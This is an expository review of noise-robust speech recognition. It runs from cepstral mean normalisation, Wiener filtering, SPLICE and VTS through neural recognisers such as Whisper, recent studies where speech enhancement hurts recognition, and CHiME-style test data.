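The table shows how the overview classifies the main methods in this section.

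| Method | Year | Changes | Distortion model | Prior knowledge | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepstral mean normalisation | 1974 | Features | Explicit | No | Point | Separate |
| Wiener filter | 1979 | Features | Explicit | No | Point | Separate |
| Multi-condition training | 1987 | Model | Implicit | Yes | Point | Separate |
| MLLR | 1995 | Model | Implicit | No | Point | Separate |
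| Vector Taylor series adaptation | 1996 | Model | Explicit | No | Point | Separate |
| SPLICE | 2000 | Features | Implicit | Yes | Point | Separate |
| Noise adaptive training (features) | 2000 | Features | Implicit | Either | Point | Joint |
| Front-end uncertainty decoding | 2002 | Both | Implicit | Yes | Uncertainty | Separate |

### Subtracting the average

Cepstral mean normalisation is the simplest of these methods. A microphone or telephone line adds the same amount h to a given cepstral feature in every frame, so the recorded value in frame t is y_t = x_t + h. The average of y over the utterance is then the average of x plus h. Subtracting the average from each frame gives

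y_t − mean(y) = x_t − mean(x)

and h has disappeared. For example, clean values of 3, 5 and 7 have an average of 5 and become −2, 0 and 2. Through a microphone that adds 4, they arrive as 7, 9 and 11, with an average of 9, and again become −2, 0 and 2.

Subtracting the average also removes whatever the speech itself contributed to it. Droppo and Acero give the extreme example of an utterance that is a single "s" sound. Its features barely change from frame to frame, so the subtraction leaves almost nothing, and the same happens to a single "f". They report that the method does no harm in a familiar environment once there are about four seconds of speech. A live system can't wait for the end of the utterance, so it subtracts a running average with a memory of at least five seconds. Long pauses also cause trouble, because the average of a recording that is nine tenths silence mostly reflects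 the silence.

Mean normalisation also helps with additive noise, although its derivation covers only the channel. Noise raises the level of the quiet parts of speech, which raises the average, and subtracting the average removes some of that increase. On Aurora 2, mean normalisation removed about 30% of the errors after either kind of training. Many systems also divide each feature by its standard deviation. Li and colleagues point out that this step doesn't correspond to undoing any particular distortion. It probably works because noise narrows the spread of feature values and the division widens it again.

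### Filtering out the noise

A Wiener filter turns down each frequency according to how noisy it is. It multiplies the amplitude at that frequency by

G = SNR / (1 + SNR)

where SNR is the plain ratio of speech power to noise power at that frequency, not its value in decibels. At a ratio of 10 (10 dB) the filter keeps 91% of the amplitude, at a ratio of 1 (0 dB) it keeps half, and at a ratio of 0.1 (−10 dB) it keeps 9%. Among filters of this kind, it gives the smallest average squared error between the filtered signal and the clean speech.

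The formula requires the power of the speech and of the noise, but the filter receives only their mixture. Engineers usually measure the noise during pauses and assume that it stays the same while the person talks. Software that looks for pauses makes more mistakes as the noise gets louder, which is when the filter is most needed. Even steady noise fluctuates from moment to moment. Where it briefly exceeds the estimate, some of it gets through while neighbouring frequencies fall silent. This leaves scattered short tones, called musical noise, which annoy listeners and cause word errors.

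Li and colleagues use the Wiener filter as an example of an old method that succeeded only after refinement. Researchers applied it to noisy speech in 1979. In 2002 a two-stage version, with its frequencies spaced along the mel scale, became the main component of ETSI's advanced front end, which made 53% fewer errors on Aurora 2 than the standard cepstral features.

### Learning corrections from paired recordings

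SPLICE, short for stereo-based piecewise linear compensation for environments, uses no equation for noise. It learns corrections from pairs of recordings, in which the same speech appears once clean and once noisy. Aurora 2 supplies such pairs, since its two training sets contain the same 8,440 utterances. Droppo, Deng and Acero (2001), in *Evaluation of the SPLICE Algorithm on the Aurora2 Database*, describe the steps:

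1. For each noise condition, fit a mixture of 256 Gaussians to the noisy features. Each Gaussian marks out a region of similar-sounding frames.
2. For each region, average the difference between the clean frame and its noisy partner. This average is the region's correction.
3. At test time, find the noise condition that best fits the incoming speech, and the region that best fits each frame.
4. Add that region's correction to the frame, after smoothing the corrections over time.

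The method can undo any consistent distortion, even one that nobody knows how to describe, provided that the training pairs contain it. With a recogniser trained on clean speech, SPLICE removed 66% of the errors on the four noises in its training pairs and 57% on the four unseen ones. With multi-condition training, it removed 23% of the errors on the seen noises but increased errors on the unseen ones by 31%, leaving no gain on average over the whole test. Multi-condition training had already given the recogniser some tolerance of unfamiliar noise, and applying corrections meant for other noises made recognition worse.

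A later version largely solved this problem by subtracting an estimate of the noise from the features before looking up the correction. The distortion equation shows why this helps. Without a channel effect, it can be rearranged as

y − n = log(1 + exp(x − n))

The value now depends only on the difference between speech and noise, not on the absolute noise level. Speech at 22 with noise at 20 and speech at 12 with noise at 10 both give 2.13, so a correction learned in one noise also fits the other. With this change and some other refinements, Droppo and colleagues cut the error rate on unseen noises from 46.6% to 12.3% after clean training, and from 12.8% to 9.0% after multi-condition training.

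They also trained SPLICE on Aurora 3's recordings from real cars, using the microphone near the talker's mouth for the clean recording in each pair. In the high-mismatch condition, the error rate fell from 48.9% to 11.4%. But few applications have such pairs, and Li and colleagues stress that the method's performance depends on how well the pairs represent the conditions of use.

### Fitting the model to the noise

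Droppo and Acero describe a brute-force way to handle any noise. The system samples the noise in the recording to be transcribed, adds it to every utterance in a clean training set, trains a new recogniser on the result, and transcribes the recording with that recogniser. They would expect excellent accuracy, but only a very small system could retrain itself for every sentence. Methods that change the model aim to approximate the retrained recogniser with less computation.

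Maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR) changes the mean μ of each Gaussian to Aμ + b, where a whole group of Gaussians shares the matrix A and the vector b. The system transcribes the recording once with the unchanged model, picks the A and b that make the recording most probable given that transcript, and then transcribes it again. With 39 features per frame, one full transform contains 1,560 numbers (39 × 39 for A and 39 for b). Droppo and Acero say MLLR needs about a minute of speech for a mild mismatch and more for a severe one. They cite a study in which it removed 25% of the errors on Aurora 2 after clean training and 9% after multi-condition training. Developers designed MLLR to adapt to new speakers, and it does not model how noise behaves.

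Vector Taylor series (VTS) adaptation applies the distortion equation to the recogniser's model. In *HMM Adaptation Using Vector Taylor Series for Noisy Speech Recognition*, Acero, Deng and colleagues start from a recogniser trained on clean speech and knowledge of the acoustic environment, and estimate the model that training on the noisy speech would have produced. Because the equation is nonlinear, a Gaussian passed through it is no longer Gaussian. VTS therefore replaces the equation with a linear approximation around the average values of speech, noise and channel.

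For a single band and no channel effect, the new average and variance are

μ_y = μ_x + log(1 + exp(μ_n − μ_x))

σ²_y = G²σ²_x + (1 − G)²σ²_n, where G = 1 / (1 + exp(μ_n − μ_x))

G is close to 1 where speech dominates, which leaves the clean Gaussian almost unchanged, and close to 0 where noise dominates, which turns it into the noise Gaussian. For example, two sounds might have clean averages of 22 and 18, each with a standard deviation of 2, in noise with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 1.

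| | Clean average | Noisy average | Clean st. dev. | Noisy st. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louder sound | 22 | 22.13 | 2 | 1.77 |
| Quieter sound | 18 | 20.13 | 2 | 0.91 |

The gap between the sounds halves from 4 to 2. The quieter sound now arrives at about 20, and an unadapted recogniser would rate it as equally likely to be either sound. The adapted model has the correct average for each sound.

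Vector Taylor series (VTS) needs only the average and variance of the noise and the average of the channel, few enough numbers to estimate from a single utterance. It was proposed in 1996, but according to Li and colleagues, it clearly outperformed other methods only about a decade later, when researchers began to re-estimate the noise and channel using a first transcript.

This accuracy takes extra computation, because VTS adaptation has to update every Gaussian in the recogniser whenever the noise changes and transcribe each recording twice. The equation also has to describe the features that the recogniser uses, so the method doesn't combine easily with even simple mean normalisation.

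VTS enhancement, a variant that needs less computation, uses the same equations with a small speech model in the front end to estimate the clean features, and leaves the recogniser unchanged. Li and colleagues report that it is slightly less accurate than full adaptation. In Droppo and Acero's tests it was slightly more accurate, with an error rate of 10.8% against 11.4%. Their front-end model, with only 32 Gaussians, was small enough to refit for every utterance, whereas they adapted the full recogniser only once for each noise condition.

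The physical model in these methods is partly a starting point for tuning. The simple distortion equation omits a cross-term containing a factor whose size can't exceed 1. When researchers treated this factor as an adjustable constant, they got their best accuracy on Aurora 2 with a value of about 2.5. Li and colleagues suggest that this impossible value makes up for errors from the linear approximation.

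### Passing on the uncertainty

A cleaned feature is only an estimate, and it is much less reliable in a frame covered by noise than in a loud vowel. Most recognisers treat every cleaned feature as exact. In *Uncertainty Decoding with SPLICE for Noise Robust Speech Recognition*, Droppo, Acero and Deng have the front end also estimate the variance of its error. The recogniser then adds this variance to the variance of each Gaussian when it compares sounds.

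Suppose that a cleaned feature has the value 3, and that two sounds have averages of 2 and 6, each with a variance of 1. If the value is exact, it is about 55 times as likely under the nearer sound. If its error variance is 9, both Gaussians widen to a variance of 10, and the ratio drops to 1.5. The frame then has little influence, so neighbouring frames and the language model determine the word.

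The researchers tested this on the Aurora 2 noises that SPLICE had been trained on, with a recogniser trained on clean speech. Because Aurora 2 includes the clean version of every utterance, they could also calculate the true size of each error and use that instead of an estimate.

| Front end | No uncertainty | Estimated by SPLICE | True error size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard features | 36.3% | n/a | 14.1% |
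| SPLICE on all features | 11.8% | 9.4% | 7.2% |

With the standard features, knowing which values were unreliable eliminated more than 60% of the errors without removing any noise. No real system has that information, but using SPLICE's estimate of it eliminated a fifth of the errors that remained after cleaning.

Missing-feature methods, a related family, mark each small patch of time and frequency as reliable or unreliable, then ignore or fill in the unreliable patches. Li and colleagues consider the marking the hardest part and report that poor marking greatly reduces accuracy.

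### Training and testing on the same processed speech

Most of the methods above assume a recogniser trained on clean speech. Li and colleagues observe that developers of real products seldom have such data, because the recordings they can gather come from many different places. A model trained on these recordings is too broad and violates VTS's assumption that the starting model describes clean speech.

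The overview's answer to both problems is joint training. In its simplest form, noise adaptive training, developers clean the noisy training data with the same process they will use later, then train the recogniser on the output. Cleaning removes much of the variation between environments, so the model can be sharper. The recogniser also learns from speech with the same leftover distortions that will be present in use. This can give better results than training on uncleaned speech with the exact noise of the test.

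A more elaborate form works on the speech model, alternating between estimating the noise and channel of each training utterance while holding the model fixed, and updating the model while holding those estimates fixed. The result approximates a model of clean speech, even though the clean speech was never recorded. Speaker adaptive training, published in 1996, uses the same approach for differences between speakers.

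Droppo and Acero's results on Aurora 2 show how much the training data matter. The table gives word error rates averaged over the three test sets and SNRs from 0 to 20 dB. For the ETSI front end and VTS enhancement, the multi-condition column reports noise adaptive training, because the training speech went through the same processing as the test speech.

| Compensation | Clean training | Multi-condition training |
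|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 9.9% |
| Mean normalisation | 28.6% | 7.0% |
| Mean and variance normalisation | 15.0% | 6.5% |
| ETSI advanced front end | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| VTS adaptation of the model | 11.4% | n/a |
| VTS enhancement | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| VTS enhancement, then mean and variance normalisation | n/a | 6.2% |

Multi-condition training without compensation had a lower error rate than any of the methods applied to a recogniser trained on clean speech. Adding compensation to multi-condition training still helped, and the best combination removed 38% of the remaining errors. Most of that gain came from normalisation, which takes a few lines of code. Adding VTS enhancement lowered the error rate only from 6.5% to 6.2%.

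VTS enhancement estimates the clean features of each frame, but a recogniser also uses the features' rates of change. When Droppo and Acero computed those rates from the cleaned features, the multi-condition error rate was 7.9%, worse than with plain normalisation. Computing them from the noisy features reduced it to 6.7%.

*Noise-resistant Feature Extraction and Model Training for Robust Speech Recognition* reports the same general result on a larger task, business news with an unlimited vocabulary. Noise-resistant features and training on noisy speech each gave significant improvements, and combining them gave the best results.

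Joint training answers the objection that multi-condition models are too broad, but only partly answers the objection that nobody can list every noise. Estimating the noise separately for each utterance helps with unfamiliar noises, as it did for SPLICE. However, cleaning based on learned corrections still depends on which noises the developers collected.

### The conclusions and the evidence for them

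Li and colleagues conclude that explicit distortion models, prior knowledge, accounting for uncertainty and joint training each have clear advantages over the alternatives, and they recommend combining them. They report that changing the model usually gives higher accuracy than changing the features but takes much more computation. They expected faster computers to shift research towards changing the model.

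The 2014 overview identifies unseen environments as the main challenge for methods that rely on prior knowledge. It also calls for special attention to noise that changes quickly, which no method that measures the noise in pauses can handle. One of the few methods it describes as well suited to such noise stores a large dictionary of short examples of speech and of noise. The method rebuilds each noisy segment as a weighted sum of these examples and keeps only the speech part. It works particularly well at signal-to-noise ratios below 0 dB and copes with background music. But it had trouble with new microphones and with noises missing from the dictionary, and researchers had yet to extend it to large vocabularies.

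These conclusions are expert judgements drawn from many separate papers. The overview ends with a table of 37 methods that gives the publication year and the five properties of each, but no error rates. Only six of the methods use uncertainty and only five use joint training, so the comparisons of those two properties rest on few examples. The papers behind the table also used different recognisers, and the DARPA and ETSI contests had shown how much the recogniser can affect the size of an improvement.

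Droppo and Acero's 2008 chapter offers a partial check because it compares many methods on one test. After clean training, explicit modelling clearly beat normalisation, by 10.8% to 15.0%. After multi-condition training, the difference was a few tenths of a point on a test with a tiny vocabulary. The case for explicit modelling is therefore strongest when developers have only clean speech for training, a situation Li and colleagues describe as rare.

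### What the overview left out, and where its methods stand now

The overview leaves out reverberation and most music and competing talkers. It also leaves out methods that combine several microphones to pick out sound from one direction, which Droppo and Acero call the first line of defence against noise. Its rankings therefore apply better to a person speaking into a phone or headset over fairly steady noise than to someone talking to a voice assistant across a room.

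MLLR, VTS adaptation and uncertainty decoding all adjust the mean or variance of a Gaussian. Single-network recognisers such as Whisper, common in 2025 and 2026, have no Gaussians, so none of these methods applies to them in its original form. Li and colleagues anticipated this problem, since by 2013 a neural network trained on noisy speech had matched the best compensated GMM-HMM on Aurora 4. They suggested using a network to produce features for a GMM-HMM, which would have kept the older methods usable.

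Methods that change only the features can still run in front of any recogniser, though they may not improve its accuracy. Multi-condition training and the rule behind joint training both carry over to neural networks unchanged. That rule is that speech should go through the same processing in training as in use.

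## What changed when neural networks were trained on noisy speech?

Multi-condition training worked far better for neural networks than it had for the GMM-HMM. Seltzer, Yu and Wang (2013), in *An Investigation of Deep Neural Networks for Noise Robust Speech Recognition*, trained a network on the multi-condition data of Aurora 4, the newspaper-reading test, without explicit noise compensation. Its word error rate (WER), averaged over the 14 test sets, was 13.4%. This matched the best published result for a GMM-HMM, which had needed elaborate compensation. Aurora 4's training and test noises overlap, which improves the results of any system trained this way, but the GMM-HMMs had the same advantage.

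In the 1990s, speech recognition researchers replaced the Gaussians with a small neural network, usually with one hidden layer, and kept the hidden Markov model for the order of the sounds. These hybrids performed about as well as ordinary GMM-HMMs. Li and colleagues credit the later jump in accuracy to three changes made together. The new networks had many layers, distinguished thousands of finely divided speech sounds, and took in a long window of neighbouring frames at once.

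### Why noisy examples help a network

The long window matters a great deal in noise. For example, we can apply the distortion equation at two noise levels to two sounds in the same frequency band, with clean log powers of 20 and 10.

| | Noise at 10 | Noise at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Louder sound (clean value 20) | 20.00 | 20.69 |
| Quieter sound (clean value 10) | 10.69 | 20.00 |

A recorded value of 20.00 could be the louder sound in weak noise or the quieter sound in strong noise. A Gaussian that describes the quieter sound in both noises must stretch from 10.69 to 20.00, where it overlaps with the louder sound. Li and colleagues criticised multi-condition training for this broadening. But if the recogniser also receives a nearby pause, where the recording contains only noise, much of the ambiguity goes away. If the pause is at 10, the value 20.00 is the louder sound. If the pause is at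 20, it is probably the quieter one, though the two sounds then differ by only 0.69, which real noise could hide.

A Gaussian mixture model could in principle use the neighbouring frames too, but they are strongly correlated with one another, and its Gaussians handle correlated inputs poorly. Neural networks don't have this problem, so developers could even go back to plain log-mel values, which gave networks significantly lower error rates than the cepstral coefficients designed for Gaussians.

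The two models also learn different things from the same noisy recording. A GMM learns to describe all the variation in a sound's features, including variation from traffic noise. A neural network learns to identify the sound, so training penalizes variation only when it leads to a wrong answer.

A network still has to be large enough to learn all this. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) compares versions of Whisper after further training on clean or noisy speech in Javanese and Sundanese. For the smallest version on Javanese, noisy training lowered the WER from 101.5% to 90.9% at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, but raised it from 60.4% to 65.1% on clean speech. The two kinds of training gave equal WERs at about 10 dB. These error rates are too high for either form of the recogniser to be of much use, but the trade-off is the same as on Aurora 2.

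### Giving the network a noise estimate

Seltzer, Yu and Wang then turned to a method they called noise-aware training. In the example above, the network has to infer the noise level from neighbouring frames. In noise-aware training, the developers instead estimate the noise in each utterance and append the estimate n̂ to the noisy features y, so the input becomes [y, n̂].

Unlike vector Taylor series (VTS) adaptation, the method does not use an equation for how noise changes speech. The network learns from the training examples how to use the extra numbers, and it transcribes each recording only once.

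They combined the noise estimates with dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step so that its output doesn't depend on just a few of them. The two additions together reduced the average WER from 13.4% to 12.4%, which is 7.5% fewer errors. Dropout isn't specific to noise, so not all of the gain counts as evidence for noise estimates.

Once neural networks replaced Gaussian models, developers also needed new ways to adapt a recogniser to a new place. Zhang, Geiger and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Environmentally Robust Speech Recognition*, warn that adjusting all of a network's weights on a few recordings tends to fit the network too closely to those recordings. One remedy is to add a single linear layer and adjust only that.

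### Cleaning the features first made things worse

In their 2013 paper, Seltzer, Yu and Wang tried cleaning the features with an enhancement method before passing them to the network. This reduced errors on speech without added noise but increased them on noisy speech, and the average word error rate rose from 13.4% to 13.8%.

The loss is small, but the same kind of step had still helped the GMM-HMM a great deal on Aurora 2, even after multi-condition training. Li and colleagues suggest that the layers of a deep network may already even out differences in noise, channel and speaker. If so, a separate cleaning step adds little, and the network cannot recover any speech that the step removes by mistake. A network that receives the noisy features can learn to clean them in whatever way best separates the sounds.

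Li and colleagues cite experiments in which enhancement still helped. A robust front end helped a network trained only on clean speech, and some methods, including VTS and DOLPHIN, also helped after multi-condition training. They attribute the latter gains to information the network lacks. VTS supplies the nonlinear distortion equation, and DOLPHIN supplies spatial information by using the direction from which sounds arrive.

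The second half of that argument is stronger than the first, because a network cannot learn where a sound came from using single-microphone recordings, no matter how many it trains on. It could, however, learn to approximate the distortion equation from enough noisy examples, so VTS should become less useful as training data grow.

### Whisper and training on the internet

Zhang and colleagues noted in 2017 that multi-condition training needs a large amount of data from many noisy places, which developers rarely have. OpenAI avoided this shortage by taking its data from the internet. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio that already had some kind of transcript. "Weak supervision" means that nobody checked these transcripts individually by hand. The researchers filtered out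 captions that looked machine-made, text in the wrong language and badly aligned transcripts, but kept the variety in the audio.

Whisper's developers added no noise to the training audio. At first they did not artificially alter the audio at all, relying instead on the diversity of the recordings. For a later version of the largest model, which produced most of the published results, they also blanked out strips of the spectrogram during training. Their approach is a different answer to the objection that nobody can list every noise in advance, because it used no such list.

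Radford and colleagues tested how well Whisper handles noise by adding white noise or the sound of a busy pub to audiobook readings from LibriSpeech. They compared it with 14 other models, 12 of which had been developed mainly on LibriSpeech. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, where the noise is barely noticeable, many of the other models beat Whisper. In pub noise, at ratios below 10 dB, all 14 did worse than Whisper.

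A second comparison uses no added noise. The researchers chose wav2vec 2.0, a model trained on LibriSpeech that had the same WER as Whisper on the easier half of that dataset, and tested both models on other speech datasets.

| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, easier half | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Read newspaper sentences | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
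| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |

Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average across all the collections. The two models performed about equally on LibriSpeech, so testing on it alone would not have shown this difference.

Model size doesn't explain the gap. The smallest Whisper has 39 million parameters and a WER of 6.7% on the easier half of LibriSpeech, yet it roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other collections. The breadth of the training data is the more likely cause, but the experiment can't show how much of the benefit comes from training on noise. Internet audio also includes more speakers, topics and microphones, and Radford and colleagues did not measure how noisy it was.

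The benefit of more data also levels off. Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized model on fractions of the collection and averaged its word error rate over 12 English test sets. The average was 30.5% with 3,405 hours, 14.4% with 13,621 hours and 10.9% with 54,486 hours. Training on the full 681,070 hours, more than twelve times as much, lowered it by one more point. They suggest that the models may have been too small or trained too briefly to use all the data, or that English recognition may be nearing the accuracy of human transcribers.

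### Enhancement before current recognisers

Enhancers changed over these years too, and most are now neural networks that learn from pairs of clean and noisy recordings. Some produce the clean signal directly. Others produce a mask, which multiplies each patch of the noisy signal in time and frequency by a number between 0 and 1, much as a Wiener filter does. In 2017, evidence suggested that these enhancers could be judged by the sound they produced. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on a noisy-speech test called CHiME-2 in which improvements in signal quality and in WER were closely correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for one microphone. They added that nobody had proved that the link holds in general.

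Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, found a case where de-noising fails badly. They took 500 recordings of mock medical consultations by employees of their company, EkaCare, which sells software in India for writing up consultations. They made nine noisy copies of each recording, three with hospital background sound, three with short bursts such as beeps and slamming doors, and three with Gaussian noise (a steady hiss). Four recognisers then transcribed every recording with and without cleaning by MetricGAN+, an enhancer trained to improve scores for how good speech sounds to people. The recognisers were Whisper large-v3, NVIDIA's Parakeet, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and EkaCare's own Parrotlet-a.

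Cleaning raised the word error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 points. The scoring treats "5mg" and "five milligrams" as the same. The results below are for the strongest level of two of the noises.

| Recogniser | Hospital background, 10 dB | After cleaning | Strongest hiss | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8% | 25.8% | 16.2% | 51.1% |
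| Parakeet | 10.9% | 16.8% | 15.6% | 27.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.3% | 12.3% | 11.2% | 57.8% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% | 9.2% | 7.7% | 22.5% |

Results were 1.3 to 3.2 points worse even on recordings without added noise, the only condition where cleaning had helped in the 2013 experiment.

The test conditions left little room for an enhancer to help. Whisper's error rate in hospital background sound was 6.5% at 50 dB, where there is almost no noise, and only 8.8% at 10 dB, so perfect cleaning could have lowered it by about two percentage points. Chondhekar and colleagues didn't test below 10 dB and say that their finding may not extend to speech weaker than the noise. They also used only one enhancer and artificial mixtures, and one of the four recognisers, Parrotlet-a, is their employer's product. That connection matters less because cleaning also made Parrotlet-a less accurate.

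They offer two explanations: recognisers trained on noisy audio no longer need enhancement, and enhancers leave artefacts that people don't notice but that affect recognisers. Their experiment can't distinguish these from a simpler explanation, that consultations in Indian English were too different from the enhancer's training data. The MetricGAN+ model they used was trained on VoiceBank, a collection of read English speech with its own set of noises.

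In *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied both the enhancer and the recogniser. They trained two enhancers, MP-SENet and Demucs, on VoiceBank speech with added noise. They tested them on VoiceBank speech with new speakers and noises, and on CHiME-4, which has real recordings made with a tablet on buses, in cafés and on streets. They used Whisper as the noise-robust recogniser and a wav2vec 2.0 model trained to transcribe LibriSpeech audiobooks as the noise-sensitive one.

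| Recogniser and test | Noisy | MP-SENet | Demucs | Noisy and MP-SENet mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, VoiceBank | 3.1% | 2.3% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Whisper, real CHiME-4 | 6.5% | 15.8% | 29.7% | 5.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0, VoiceBank | 11.4% | 8.1% | 10.6% | 7.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0, real CHiME-4 | 42.2% | 30.9% | 59.0% | 24.0% |

So enhancement can help Whisper when the enhancer is good and the recordings resemble its training data. On CHiME-4, the same enhancer more than doubled Whisper's errors but cut wav2vec 2.0's by over a quarter. That fits the 2014 overview's account of recognisers trained on clean speech. But not every enhancer helps such a recogniser, since Demucs made even wav2vec 2.0 much worse on these recordings.

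The last column supports the idea that artefacts do much of the damage. Li, Liu and colleagues mixed some of the noisy signal y back into the enhanced signal x̂:

mixture = S × y + (1 − S) × x̂, where S = conf(y) / (conf(y) + conf(x̂))

Here conf is the recogniser's confidence in its transcript of each version. If it is 0.9 for the noisy version and 0.6 for the enhanced one, S is 0.6. Mixing noise back into cleaned speech gave fewer errors than either version alone in all four rows. But with Demucs on CHiME-4, Whisper did slightly worse on the mixture than on the untouched recording, with an error rate of 6.6% against 6.5%.

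Choosing the version with the higher confidence worked less well on CHiME-4 because Parakeet sometimes gave the worse transcript the higher confidence. This happened in 240 (22%) of the 1,099 utterances that it transcribed better in one version than in the other.

### One enhancer, two recognisers

A study from the Japanese company NTT, *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (2026), gives the clearest example of an enhancer whose value depends on the recogniser that follows it. Ashihara, Horiguchi and colleagues built two recognisers on WavLM, a large network that had learned general features of speech from audio without transcripts. One recogniser used WavLM's features directly. The other first replaced each frame's features with a token, the label of the nearest of 1,000 clusters, which makes the input much shorter. The table gives WER on real CHiME-4 recordings.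 Developers use the development set to make their choices and the test set for the final score.

| Recogniser | Enhancement | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | None | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| Features | TF-GridNet | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Tokens | None | 12.6% | 13.5% |
| Tokens | TF-GridNet | 6.7% | 12.4% |
| Tokens | Network trained to output clean tokens | 4.5% | 6.5% |

On the test set, the enhancer TF-GridNet raised the error rate of one recogniser and lowered that of the other. Recognisers that use tokens probably gain more from enhancement because rounding each frame to a cluster magnifies noise. A small disturbance can push a frame into a different cluster, and the recogniser then receives the wrong label with no indication that the frame was close to the right cluster.

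With the first recogniser, TF-GridNet reduced errors by more than a third on the development set but increased them by a fifth on the test set. The development results would therefore have misled anyone building that recogniser into adopting TF-GridNet.

Ashihara and colleagues halved the token recogniser's errors by training WavLM itself to turn noisy speech into the tokens of the matching clean speech, as the last row shows. In a separate comparison, retraining WavLM together with the feature-based recogniser also worked better than putting TF-GridNet in front of it. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports something similar for speech impaired by poor muscle control. Enhancement helped Whisper as OpenAI released it, but gave no general further gain once the researchers had trained Whisper on such speech.

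Better sound quality does not reliably predict better speech recognition. In *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) used SAM-Audio, a general model for separating sounds, to clean recordings before passing them to five sizes of Whisper. On noisy English, SAM-Audio brought 72% of the recordings closer to their clean originals, yet the word error rate (WER) rose for every size of Whisper. The result for Whisper large-v3 deserves little weight. Its WER was 119% even before cleaning, far above that of the much smaller base version, so something other than noise had gone wrong. The base version's result is more informative, and its WER doubled from 10.5% to 21.7%.

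Each of these results comes from a particular enhancer, recogniser and kind of recording, so a developer who changes the recogniser has to test the old compensation step again, both on and off. Switching it off can be difficult. Chondhekar and colleagues began their study because the computers in their customers' clinics capture sound through the operating system, which often suppresses noise by default before the recogniser receives the audio.

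## Does artificially added noise predict performance on real recordings?

Methods usually rank in the same order on artificial mixtures as on real recordings, but the mixtures are poor predictors of error rates. They are badly misleading for methods that depend on something the mixing left out. The best evidence comes from CHiME (Computational Hearing in Multisource Environments), a series of public tests that began in 2011. The first rounds added speech to noise from a family's house, and later ones recorded people talking on buses, at dinner parties and in meetings.

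### What mixing offers and what it leaves out

Speech recorded in real places costs more than speech with artificially added noise, and it usually lacks a known noise level and a clean original. *A Categorization of Robust Speech Processing Datasets* (Le Roux and Vincent, 2014) compares dozens of speech datasets on points like these. Aurora 2, which uses added noise, included the clean original of every utterance and was free to anyone who owned the TIDIGITS recordings, which cost $500. CU-Move, with 286 hours of speech recorded in cars, cost $25,000 and had no clean reference signal.

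Ravanelli, Svaizer and Omologo (2017), in *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition*, point out that simulation also spares researchers from recording in every place they want to test. Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, add that it lets organisers test one part of a system at a time, such as the front end.

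Ribas, Vincent and Calvo (2016) list common faults in recordings with artificially added noise in *A study of speech distortion conditions in real scenarios*. Some researchers add noise without reverberation, or reverberation without noise, although a real room has both. Others use random hiss, or combine separately recorded sounds instead of recording a whole scene. Many take their noise levels from a short list, which favours systems that have learned those exact levels. The speech often comes from someone who could not hear the noise.

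The right test conditions also depend on the application. For someone speaking to an office access-control device from 30 to 70 cm away, Ribas and colleagues calculated signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) between 1 and 28 dB. For a voice-controlled kitchen device used from 5 cm to 5 m away, the range was −31 to 23 dB. Reverberation in the kitchen also varies, mostly with distance, and the sound that travels straight from the mouth can be 22 dB stronger or weaker than the reflected sound. A test that chooses noise and reverberation independently will include combinations that don't occur in either place.

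### Noise from one house

In 2010 Christensen, Barker and colleagues, in *The CHiME corpus*, set out to make mixtures that were both natural and controlled. They objected that Aurora 2 added the same noise at every level, so a test could contain the din of a busy cafeteria 20 dB below the speech, a combination nobody would hear in real life. They also objected that a recogniser could largely solve its digit task from the vowels alone. Vowels are the loudest parts of speech, and few English digits share one ("five" and "nine" do), so a system could score well in noise without recognising consonants.

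A dummy head with microphones in its ears recorded about 40 hours of background noise in the lounge and kitchen of a Victorian semi-detached house. The noise came from two adults, two children, a television, a washing machine, a games console and gerbils. The speech came from Grid, a collection of six-word commands that each contain a letter and a digit. The names of many letters, such as B, D, P and T, differ only in a consonant.

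They then measured how the room changed a sound travelling from a point two metres in front of the head, and applied the same change to the Grid sentences. To set the volume, they matched the loudness of a person reading Grid sentences across the real room. To get each SNR they wanted, they searched the house recordings for a suitable stretch of noise instead of turning the speech or the noise up or down. The mixtures ranged from −6 to 18 dB, and the speech was hard to hear only when the house had been loud.

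With this method, the kind of noise can change along with its strength. In CHiME-2, which used the same procedure, the 9 dB mixtures contain mostly steady background sound, while the −6 dB ones typically contain sudden events. The fall in accuracy between them therefore reflects both changes, whereas Aurora 2 varies the two separately.

Christensen and colleagues also acknowledged that their talkers did not react to the noise in the house, whereas real people raise their voices or wait for a lull.

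### How much difference a raised voice makes

Ribas and colleagues estimated the size of that gap from published measurements of how loudly people talk. For a listener one metre away and noise of N decibels, between 45 and 82, the speech level is roughly

speech level = S + c × (N − 45)

S is between 53 and 59 dB, depending on the person, and c is between 0.5 and 0.7. With S = 56 and c = 0.6, a person speaks at 65 dB in 60 dB of noise and at 77 dB in 80 dB of noise. The SNR falls from 5 to −3 dB, but it would have fallen to −15 dB if the voice had stayed at 65 dB. People also raise their voices for a distant listener by about as much as the distance weakens the sound, until they can speak no louder.

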